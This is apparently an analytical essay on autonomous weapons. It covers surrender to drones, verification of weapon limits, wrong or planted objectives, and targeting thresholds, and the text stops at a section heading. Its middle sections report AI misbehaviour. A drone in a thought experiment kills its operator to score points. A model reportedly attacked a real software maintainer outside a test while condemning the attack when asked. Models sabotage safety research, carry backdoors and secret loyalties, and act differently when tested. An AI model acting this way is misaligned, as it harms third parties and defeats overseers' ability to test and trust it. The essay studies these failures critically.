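Soldiers already surrender to drones. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) describes the Ukrainian programme "I Want to Live", which invites Russian soldiers to arrange their surrender through a hotline. The soldier goes to an agreed place, waits for a quadcopter, keeps it in sight and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and he then follows it to Ukrainian troops. Ukraine's defence ministry said the programme had received 1.2 million inquiries by early 2023, and it had published video of one such surrender.

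DroneXL (2026) reports that Russian troops near Kharkiv surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot with no Ukrainian soldiers in the area. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in a counter-offensive in the Donbas, where it placed remotely controlled ground robots behind Russian lines.

In the hotline programme, the operator moves the drone up and down to show a surrendering soldier that a person has seen and understood him. If a drone flies on without this signal, the soldier cannot know whether the operator missed him or is ignoring him, or whether there is an operator at all. If the drone is autonomous and attacks human shapes, standing still in the open with both hands up is about the worst thing he could do.

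Whether software could recognise surrender is disputed. The philosopher Sparrow (2015) argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that this is much harder than recognising a tank. The weapon must detect that soldiers have dropped their rifles, left cover and raised their hands, and the accepted signals vary between countries and types of unit. Surrender also depends on intention, because soldiers must intend to stop fighting and intend others to recognise this. Some soldiers only pretend to surrender. If a weapon treated every raised hand as surrender, enemy soldiers could raise their hands when it arrived and start shooting again when it left.

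*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the law does not require a machine to infer a soldier's hidden intentions, because soldiers must make it clear that they are surrendering. The 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". According to the article, machines can reliably recognise patterns such as laid-down arms and raised hands, and some systems already do.

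The newer article is more convincing on perception because computer vision has improved enormously since 2015. Feigned surrender is still a problem, and Sparrow describes how a similar problem can arise without bad faith. A robot that cannot take prisoners leaves soldiers who surrender to it where they are, and if nobody comes for them within a reasonable time, they may be entitled to take up arms again. Each side might then start to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

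A soldier will raise his hands only if he expects the weapon to respond, so a feature that recognises surrender will save few people unless the enemy knows about it. The force would have to announce the feature, which would encourage the fake surrenders Sparrow worries about.

The law on surrendering to aircraft is also unsettled. Some lawyers hold that ground troops cannot surrender to an aircraft because its crew cannot take them into custody. Articles of War recalls that American Apache pilots in Iraq killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that this was not possible. It takes the more common view that the answer depends on the circumstances. If the strict view applied to autonomous drones, their makers would not need to design them to recognize surrender. Sparrow thinks that would have a serious drawback, since using a weapon that hunts over a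 wide area for hours and to which nobody can surrender comes close to ordering that no prisoners be taken, which the law forbids.

### Soldiers' orders are secret too

Armed forces kept their objectives secret long before they had robots. A villager watching a patrol come up the road does not know its rules of engagement, and the patrol's commander has good reason not to make them public. The villager knows even less about an artillery battery 20 kilometres away.

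Still, she knows a lot about soldiers. She expects them to react to a weapon, be nervous at night, understand what a white cloth means and notice that someone is carrying a child. She can also shout to them. Sparrow attributes this skill at reading other people's intentions to a long evolutionary history. Armstrong and Mindermann's work shows why the skill matters. If behaviour alone is never enough to identify a goal, people who agree about each other's goals must be relying on shared assumptions. A villager and a foreign conscript share many of these assumptions, but neither can safely apply them to a classifier, which may ignore a rifle and react to the shape of a wheelbarrow.

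This counter-reply is strong for encounters at close range, but weak for much of modern war. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that pilots and artillery crews often cannot tell whether an enemy is wounded or helpless, and that the law judges them by the information they reasonably had. People under a barrage also have nobody to signal to. But a shell lands within a minute or so at a place somebody chose, while an autonomous drone can stay overhead for hours and pick among the people below. This resembles the work of a patrol, but people cannot deal with the drone in any of the ways they can deal with a patrol.

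### What outsiders could learn in advance

The simplest remedy is for a force to publish limits on what its autonomous weapons attack. If the limit is "only radars and warships", a civilian can act on it without understanding any software. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* observes that weapons aimed at equipment also make fairly predictable mistakes. An anti-tank system, for example, might hit heavy construction vehicles. The article defends such weapons, but its point is also a good reason to publish target profiles, because a builder who knows that anti-tank drones are in the area can avoid taking an excavator out.

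Sparrow discusses narrower limits proposed by John Canning, an early participant in the American debate. A robot would attack only unmanned systems, only forces that are firing at the time, or only weapons and not the people holding them. Sparrow objects that enemy troops would stop shooting whenever such a robot came near. That would be fine for civilians, but it gives an army a reason to drop the limit when the war goes badly. In Bayes' rule, a published limit changes the observer's prior, and only by as much as she trusts the government that published it.

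A light or radio signal on a weapon could show that it is in autonomous mode, but it would also help enemy gunners find it, so few armies would want one. Sparrow considers "surrender beacons", which people could carry to send an agreed radio signal that autonomous weapons must respect. The beacons might suit ships, aircraft and tanks, and a similar signal could protect hospital ships. But it is hard to imagine every infantryman carrying one, let alone every insurgent. And if the beacon became the only recognised way to surrender to a machine, a soldier whose beacon had a dead battery could not surrender to one.

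### Sealed logs

An investigator could learn much more from a record that nobody can secretly alter. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed one for a treaty that would require a human decision behind each attack. When an operator gives the command to fire, the console saves the video and data on the screen, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record. A device of openly known design, which they call a "glass box", computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the command. The hash is a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone changed a single bit of it.

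A second box on the weapon stores the time of firing and receives the same code over the radio link. Inspectors collect the codes from time to time. They cannot learn anything about tactics from the codes, but after a suspicious attack, the state can produce the original record and the inspectors can check it against the code. If the weapon fired before the operator's command, the command did not cause the attack.

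The scheme can provide good evidence that a person gave an order, but not that the person thought about it. It also requires a working link, which many autonomous weapons lack. But a force could use the same method before launch to seal a record containing the target profile, classifier file, threshold, permitted area and time, and fallbacks. The record would survive the explosion, and investigators could later run the same classifier the drone used. They would still lack the drone's last images, and the state could use an unregistered drone or refuse to open the record. The record also wouldn't help the people below while the drone was flying.

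### Why inspectors struggle to find autonomy

Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to check, because an inspector can see that a vehicle has no room for a crew. A ban on autonomy alone would be harder to check. A remotely controlled drone may already track and rank targets while it waits for a human to approve an attack, and removing that step could be as simple as changing a software setting. They call it "virtually impossible" to prove that a drone has no option to attack without approval.

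*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that nuclear inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used detectors to tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. AI has no comparable test. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which deals more with the development of AI than with weapons, concludes that satellites and other remote monitoring are poor at finding violations in software, and that on-site inspections need the state's consent. Even a thorough inspection of a drone reveals little about the software updates it receives afterward.

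In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann hoped that powerful autonomous weapons would at least need large test programmes, which are hard to hide. That seems less likely now that a small team can write targeting software for a cheap computer. Tests over enemy territory can still be discovered because they leave wreckage, which is how Ukraine learned of Russia's tests.

Secure hardware might help in the longer run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that chips able to prove what they are running could verify limits on drones, but calls the idea speculative. Somebody would have to turn a promise such as "no attacks on people" into a rule that a chip can check. The state that owns the drones would also have to show that it could not swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war broke out. If the chip only reports what it is running and does not restrict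 it, the state can stop the reports at any time.

States have practical reasons to resist disclosure. An enemy who knew that a classifier relied on canvas covers would remove them or put them on decoys, and one who knew the classifier's threshold could test camouflage against it. Manufacturers want to protect commercial secrets, and a government may not want to give evidence to a future war crimes investigator. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, finds that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. An army that expects to learn more from captured drones than from inspections has less reason to accept inspections of its own weapons.

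These objections apply much more to the classifier and the threshold than to the broad class of target. Türkiye's statement at the United Nations concerned source code and training data, and a government could withhold both and still announce that its autonomous weapons do not attack people. The announcement would somewhat restrict what the military could do, and the enemy might exploit it by moving ammunition on foot. But it would reveal very little about how the software works, and a civilian under the drone would learn what she most needs to know, which is whether it attacks people.

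## Can the force that owns the robot be wrong about its objective?

A force's promise that its weapon does not attack people protects civilians only if the force is right about the weapon. Unlike outsiders, the force can read the settings, question the contractor and test the weapon on a range as often as it likes. But it can still be wrong about the objective. The written goal may leave out something the commander wanted, training may teach the software a different goal from the one its developers intended, or somebody may deliberately plant an objective.

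A wrong objective is a different problem from ordinary classifier error, in which the drone looks for the right thing but mistakes a tractor for it. A better camera would help with classifier error, but it would make a drone with the wrong objective more effective at pursuing that objective.

### The written goal leaves something out

Software trained by reinforcement learning, often in a simulator, does whatever earns it the most points. If the points measure something slightly different from what the developers wanted, the software can score well by doing something they would never have approved. Researchers call this specification gaming.

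Suppose the contractor trained the road drone in a simulator, giving it one point for each military truck it destroyed. One explosion can destroy two trucks if they are close together, so the software learns to wait until they bunch up, which in the simulator happens at a narrow bridge. On the real road, families leaving the village also bunch up there. The contractor's records show excellent results because the simulator contained no families and the score took nothing off for killing them.

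The most famous case of specification gaming by a weapon never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying enemy air defences and lost points when a human operator forbade a strike. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said, according to IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*. In his account, developers then penalised the drone for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to call off strikes.

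News outlets reported this as a simulation the Air Force had run. Spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the Air Force had conducted "any such AI-drone simulations", according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* also quotes him as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

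Simple arithmetic shows why he found it plausible. Suppose each of ten missile sites is worth 10 points and the operator vetoes four of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores 60 points, while one that first kills the operator scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that score to 50, so obeying scores higher. But if the drone destroys the tower instead, it avoids the penalty and scores 100. Developers could remove the gain from silencing the operator by awarding points for vetoed strikes too. The software might then favour targets that the operator is likely to veto, because those earn points without effort.

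The story requires, though, that the drone's software learn by trial and error in a simulator where it can attack the operator and the tower, with enough attempts to discover that doing so raises its score. As far as anyone has reported, the drones over Zaporizhzhia recognised objects and flew at them, and software like that cannot discover that killing its operator is worth 40 points.

Specification gaming is common. In 2016 the American AI company OpenAI described software it had trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) discusses a more recent version, in which AI research agents secretly use data from the test they will face so that their method passes an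 automated review.

A goal can also be incomplete when no scoring is involved. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a state that hurries to replace its soldiers with robots during a crisis. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Each instruction is reasonable, and the robots behave well until the head of state gives an illegal order, which they sometimes obey. The scenario is hypothetical and assumes machines far more capable than today's drones, but failing to rank two instructions that can conflict is an ordinary drafting mistake.

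People can at least read a written goal. Someone who knows the district could read the road drone's scoring rule and ask who else uses the bridge.

### Training teaches a different goal

Sometimes the written goal is correct, but the software learns a different goal that scores equally well in training. The difference appears only when conditions change. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

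Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained software to play a simple video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the software usually ran past it to the right-hand end. It still avoided the monsters and jumped the gaps well, so it had kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

Suppose the road drone's training pictures show military trucks in columns and each farm vehicle on its own. The objectives "attack military trucks" and "attack trucks in a column" then lead to the same decision for every picture. They also lead to the same decisions on the test range if the army drives its own trucks in columns there. On the night the authorities lift the curfew and evacuate the village, the farmers leave together in a column, and a drone with the second objective could attack them.

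The owner here faces the same ambiguity as a resident watching the drone from below, because two objectives would produce the same behaviour. Unlike the resident, the owner can test the drone by putting a column of farm vehicles on the test road. But somebody has to think of that test first, and there is no obvious end to the list of ways battle might differ from training.

(For a drone that only classifies and dives, the line between a wrong goal and poor recognition is blurry. One could equally say that the drone has a bad idea of what a military truck looks like. The useful distinction is whether its mistakes are scattered or all point the same way, because a column of evacuees would then lose many vehicles instead of one.)

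Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can misgeneralise much more broadly. After developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect advice, it may misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have produced it in several families of models and with several training methods. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training at Anthropic. When Anthropic later used the model for safety research on real code, it tried to sabotage the work. So specification gaming in training can lead to misgeneralisation afterwards.

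This would apply to a language model that planned strikes or gave orders to a group of drones, but little of it applies to a classifier that can only output a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.93".

### A model that attacked while its answers condemned the attack

The most detailed recent case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

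UK AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team found out when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

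Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They gave Mythos 5 more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked it directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 such pieces of evidence. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That failure rate would be too high for a military robot ordered to spare a hospital.

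Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. This count depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect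 that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They also suggest that safety training may influence a model's answers to direct questions more than its behaviour during a long, difficult task. They describe their evidence for these causes as indirect.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in 0 to 8 per cent. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as failing to create an email account, rather than the harm the attack would do.

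Järviniemi and colleagues tested only hacking tasks and offer no evidence about other settings. The software on a small attack drone can't reason its way into an action. But for a language model that directs drones, the Mythos 5 results suggest that a correct answer to a question such as whether it would hit an ambulance is weak evidence of what it will do several hours into a mission. An army that wants to use such a model will be tempted to check it by asking questions of this kind.

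### Somebody plants an objective

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen signal, called a trigger. A drone with a backdoor might pass every test and then ignore any truck with a certain mark on its roof, or attack any vehicle with that mark. An enemy intelligence service could use a backdoor that makes the drone ignore marked trucks to protect its own side's vehicles. A backdoor that makes the drone attack is more dangerous to civilians, particularly if the mark also occurs by chance.

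A person can plant a backdoor without access to the finished weapon. If they slip poisoned examples into the training data, the software may learn the hidden behaviour. For the road drone, this person could work for the contractor or the company that labels the pictures.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a few bad training examples can have more effect when developers mix them with many good ones. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small classifier to read handwritten digits, using a white patch in the corner of the image as the trigger. The poisoned data covered only the digits 0 to 4, but after training on it the classifier misread 9.8 per cent of the other digits as a 7 when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Without the patch, the classifier almost never made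 this mistake.

Their explanation is like the reasoning of a diner who falls ill each time he has fish with white wine. He can't tell which made him ill and may blame the fish. If he then eats fish several times without wine and stays well, he'll blame the wine. Similarly, the clean images show the classifier that digits without the patch have their normal labels, so the odd label must go with the patch.

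In a similar experiment, researchers trained a language model on lists of numbers that contained no German. Nobody could have told from reading the lists that they would make the model answer in German. It never did so when trained on the poisoned lists alone, but with enough clean lists added, it answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts containing a particular name, and never for other names.

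Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and with poison they made themselves, and recognising digits is much easier than recognising trucks from the air. Even so, their digit experiment is closer to a drone's target recognition than anything else in this year's research on language models. Their result means a force can't establish that training data is safe by checking each batch separately.

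Screening training data can fail in other ways. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that one of Anthropic's Claude models, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned. The screen was similar to one Anthropic uses in production, but Anthropic has other safeguards and never deployed the resulting models. A defence contractor with a weaker screen, or none, would be easier to fool.

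Davidson and colleagues worry more about secret loyalties than about backdoors. A backdoor produces a few abnormal behaviours chosen in advance, whereas a secretly loyal system would flexibly pursue the interests of one person or group while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Their main example is a fleet of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. They think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also do it.

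In April 2025 they thought it very difficult to secretly insert such a loyalty into a prominent AI system, because it took a lot of technical work and somebody would notice. They expected this protection to weaken once AI systems did that work. The result from Balcells Obeso and colleagues gives this some support, since a model wrote the harmful data. But making a small model misaligned is very different from making an army's robots loyal to one man. A drone that recognises propane tanks can't be loyal to anybody, because it has no representation of whose interests an attack would serve.

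A model may also favour its supplier even if nobody planned it. Qureshi, in a summary of the interview with Evans, reports an experiment in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This is much less serious than a coup, but an army that asks a model which company's drones to buy has reason to be careful.

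### What a clean test record can show

The natural response to all this is to test the weapon. Suppose a drone makes a wrongful attack with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through $n$ trials without a wrongful attack is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this equal to 5 per cent and solve for $p$:

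$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. The true rate could be zero, but if it were above 1 per cent, 300 clean trials in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Trials with no wrongful attack | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrongful attacks this would allow in 10,000 uses |
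| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A drone that has made no wrongful attacks in 300 trials could still kill the wrong people in as many as 100 of 10,000 uses, or 1 per cent. A single wrongful attack in those trials would raise this upper bound to about 1.6 per cent.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, which is a strong assumption. The force learns much less from 300 flights over the same range, past the same dozen trucks in the same weather, than from 300 flights in different places. If the classifier or the threshold changes, the earlier trials also become a record of a different weapon. The force can run 30,000 trials in a simulator, but the bound then applies to the simulator, which may not include families at the bridge.

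The bound also covers only situations like those in the test. Let $s$ be the share of real encounters that are unlike anything the force tried. In the worst case the drone attacks wrongly in all of them, so the most one can say about the overall rate is

$$p \le (1-s)\,\frac{3}{n} + s$$

If 5 per cent of encounters are new, like the one with the evacuation column, and the force has run 300 clean trials, the bound is about 6 per cent. A million more trials of the same kind would not bring it below 5 per cent. To reduce $s$, the share of new encounters, the force has to test in more varied conditions, and it usually doesn't know what $s$ is. This is how goal misgeneralisation goes undetected in testing.

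A backdoor is worse than an accidental fault because the person who planted it decides when the trigger appears. Suppose the trigger is a pattern that occurs by chance in one street scene in a million. The chance of seeing it in 300 random trials is about 0.03 per cent. The drone's true failure rate on the test range may be close to zero, but it will still attack every time somebody paints the pattern on a roof. However many random trials the force runs, it will learn little about how often an enemy will use the trigger.

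The test itself can be the trigger. Volkswagen put ordinary code in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution properly only during the test. The American authorities exposed this in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust on real roads. A drone could detect that it is on a test range from its coordinates or from the absence of a live warhead.

A language model can behave differently in tests even if nobody programmed it to. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement would remain if the models believed the situation was real.

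Testing is still worth doing because it catches common faults and provides most of the evidence for the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons. Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random, by trying odd markings, unusual traffic and false satellite positions. Any failure they find this way is informative, but if they find none, the $3/n$ formula doesn't apply, because they didn't draw their trials at random from the conditions the drone will meet.

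### Proofs, looking inside, and checking suppliers

Formal verification proves mathematically that software obeys a stated rule for every possible input, and it suits the simple outer limits of a weapon well. Developers could prove that the road drone's software never issues an attack command outside the permitted six kilometres, after three in the morning, or for a score below 0.90. The proof would hold whatever the classifier had learned, so even software with a planted objective could issue attack commands only within those limits.

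A proof about the software would not show whether the drone attacks only military trucks. That would require defining "military truck" in terms of pixels, and developers train a classifier because nobody can write that definition. Researchers can prove more limited things, such as that small changes in brightness won't alter how the classifier labels a given picture. The proof also depends on the sensor readings being correct, and a false satellite signal could place the drone over the permitted road when it is over the village. Since the proof compares the software with the written goal, it doesn't cover anything the goal leaves out.

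Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. For an image classifier, developers can map which parts of a picture contribute most to the score. If the canvas cover accounts for nearly all of the score, they know something is wrong before the robot attacks a farmer with a canvas cover.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises several years of experiments on language models, with mixed but encouraging results. In January 2024 its researchers trained models to be secretly malicious and found that safety training did not reliably remove the deception. Three months later they reported that a simple detector could predict from such a model's internal activity when it was about to behave dangerously. In 2025 they built auditing agents that uncovered hidden goals, and in 2026 they released 56 models with implanted behaviours for others to practise on.

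In these experiments, researchers had planted the hidden behaviour themselves. An army that inspects a drone doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so if it finds nothing, it can't tell whether the drone has no hidden behaviour or the search missed it. Davidson and colleagues also warn that auditors may lack access to a model's internals and training data, and may have weaker AI tools than the company they are auditing.

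They recommend examining the model together with its training data and the code used to train it. They also want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised company does not control the whole force. A force could apply the same idea to a single drone by requiring two classifiers from different suppliers to agree before it attacks. Somebody who had planted a backdoor in only one of them could then no longer make the drone attack a bus, but could still stop it from attacking a military truck, because either classifier could block an attack. That kind of failure is safer for civilians, though the army may object to it.

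This works only if the suppliers are actually independent. Davidson and colleagues note that systems that look different may all derive from one compromised model, or that the same compromised AI researchers may have designed them all. Two honest companies can also buy pictures from the same source, and both their classifiers may then learn to attack columns.

A force can confirm that the software on its drones is the version it tested by comparing hashes, the short codes that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for sealing records of attacks. This check is easy and rules out later tampering with the file, but it doesn't rule out poisoned training data added before the tests. To look for poisoned data, inspectors need the complete training set, which may not exist in one place. The manufacturer has its own pictures, the labelling company has others, and the army may add photographs of local trucks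 after delivery. Each batch could pass inspection, and if Clarke and colleagues' result holds for larger systems, the army's own clean photographs could make a backdoor work.

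## How can a robot that works as designed still kill civilians?

The road drone can kill civilians even if nobody has tampered with it and its software learned exactly the goal its developers wanted. It attacks anything that matches its target profile closely enough, and some civilians and their property will match. Choosing the profile and the attack threshold is a moral decision, because these settings determine which civilians are at risk from the drone's mistakes and how many of them a force will accept killing to hit its targets. Engineers often make this decision, and they may regard it as a technical one.

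### What fits the profile

The things that match a weapon's target profile are never quite the same as the things its designers want to attack. An anti-personnel mine has about the simplest profile possible. Article 36 describes a common type that explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms, while an anti-vehicle mine might need 150. The 10-kilogram mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but it is also working as designed when a goat or a seven-year-old child sets it off.

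Better sensors allow a weapon's target profile to fit the intended target more closely. A profile based on the sound of one particular enemy ship will rarely match anything else. But a narrow profile has few uses and misses real targets whose readings are slightly off, so armies have a reason to widen it. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles could send it to a district where farmers also drive, and it would attack their vehicles too. If the testers tried it only on armoured vehicles, they may have told the commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles.

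Profiles of people are harder to write, because they usually rely on stand-ins for what makes someone a lawful target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls these proxy features. Even a uniform is a proxy for membership in the enemy's forces, which is what makes a soldier a lawful target. Uniforms are very good proxies in a war between regular armies, but where fighters don't wear them, software may have to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's illustration, a person with all ten suspicious features might have a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter, and a person with nine of them 75 or 80 per cent.

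Wolf's main case is Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends human targets but does not itself attack. According to a disputed report, it gave nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based partly on features such as frequent changes of phone or address. Civilians also change address often when their city is being bombed, so this feature could lead the system to recommend them as targets.

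The choice of proxy determines which civilians are likely to be mistaken for fighters. If a fighter is profiled as an "adult man with a long object", the risk falls on farmers and shepherds. Article 36 notes that American assessments of drone strikes reportedly assumed that men of military age were combatants. An engineer who adds "adult male" to a profile because it improves test results builds a similar assumption into a weapon, possibly without discussing it with anyone outside the project.

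### The same classifier in a village and on a military road

In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters in ordinary clothes. A drone's classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians, and the drone attacks everyone it classes as a fighter. It therefore attacks 19 of the 20 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so 72 per cent of the people it attacks are civilians.

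Now suppose a classifier with the same accuracy sorts 100 vehicles on a road near the front, 90 of them military. On average the drone attacks 85.5 military vehicles and 0.5 civilian ones, so 0.6 per cent of its 86 attacks are mistakes.

In general, if a proportion $r$ of the people or vehicles in an area are valid targets, and the classifier marks a share $t$ of the valid targets and a share $f$ of everything else, then

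$$\text{share of attacks that are wrongful} = \frac{(1-r)\,f}{r\,t + (1-r)\,f}$$

Statisticians call $r$ the base rate. In the table, $t$ stays at 95 per cent and $f$ at 5 per cent, and only the base rate changes.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters attacked | Civilians attacked | Share of attacks on civilians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
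| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |

The software is identical in every row, so the commander who decides where to use it affects the risk as much as the engineers who built it. A manufacturer that tested it on equal numbers of fighters and civilians could truthfully report that 95 per cent of its attacks hit the right people, and a buyer could then use it in the village, where only 2 per cent of the residents are fighters. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because software that never attacked anybody in the village would still classify 98 per cent of the residents correctly.

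Low base rates are realistic. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog describes modern conflict as full of fighters who wear no uniform and who move and hide among civilians. The same arithmetic applies to software that finds damaged buildings in photographs. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) calculates that if 5 per cent of a city's buildings are damaged, the false positive rate must stay below 0.58 per cent for 90 per cent of the alarms to be right, even if the software misses no damaged buildings. In the village, the rate would have to stay below about 0.2 per cent, so the classifier could be wrong about only one civilian in roughly 450, instead of one in 20.

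The village example understates the risk to civilians in one respect, because it assumes that the software judges each person only once. A drone that circles for an hour judges the same people many times. If its looks at a person were independent and it attacked after any single positive result, a civilian's chance of being picked out would rise from 5 per cent in one look to 40 per cent in ten. Requiring two independent looks to agree would instead reduce the 49 civilians picked out to two or three, and would spare only about one more fighter. But real looks through the same camera are far from independent. If a man's spade resembles a rifle in one frame, it will probably resemble one in the next.

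### What an attack threshold implies

So far the classifier has answered yes or no. Suppose instead that it gives a score, and that the score is the probability $p$ that the object is a valid target. A correct attack is worth $b$ to the force, a wrongful one costs $c$, and holding fire counts as zero. Attacking then has a positive expected value only if

$$p\,b - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

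If a wrongful attack is as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 0.5. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Cost of a wrongful attack | Threshold | Is a vehicle with $p$ = 0.80 attacked? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth of $b$ | 0.09 | Yes |
| Equal to $b$ | 0.50 | Yes |
| Twice $b$ | 0.67 | Yes |
| Ten times $b$ | 0.91 | No |
| A hundred times $b$ | 0.99 | No |

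The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of harm to benefit that a threshold implies. An engineer who sets the road drone's threshold at 0.90 is treating a wrongful attack as nine times as bad as a correct one is good. At 0.70, the ratio is only 2.3. The engineer may have picked 0.90 because it gave the best test results, without considering the ratio, but the drone will attack the same targets either way. In the village, each person the classifier marks has a 28 per cent chance of being a fighter, so a force that attacked all of them would be treating the killing of a civilian as less than two fifths as bad as the killing of a fighter is good.

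Wolf describes the same trade-off from the army's side. Suppose that 99 per cent of the people who match a profile completely are real targets, but only half of the real targets match it completely. Requiring a complete match then spares nearly all civilians but lets half of the real targets escape. Accepting a 90 per cent match catches more real targets but also more civilians. Wolf holds that a commander has to quantify both effects and weigh them.

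A fair objection is that the law of war does not let a force justify wrongful attacks by counting correct ones. The formula only shows what a given threshold implies and doesn't make it lawful. Using a single $c$ is also crude, since burning an empty farm truck is much less bad than burning a school bus, and one threshold for "vehicles" treats these mistakes alike. A force could set a higher threshold for anything shaped like a bus, but it would then miss some buses full of soldiers.

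An observer who knows neither $b$ nor $c$ can't predict what the drone will do. For example, a farmer's truck may look fairly military, so that the drone gives it a probability of 0.80. The drone will attack if its owners regard a mistake as three times as bad as a success is good, but spare the farmer if they regard it as five times as bad. Their valuation may also change. An army in retreat may value destroying an ammunition truck more than it did a month before, which would lower the threshold.

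### When a score of 0.90 doesn't mean 90 per cent

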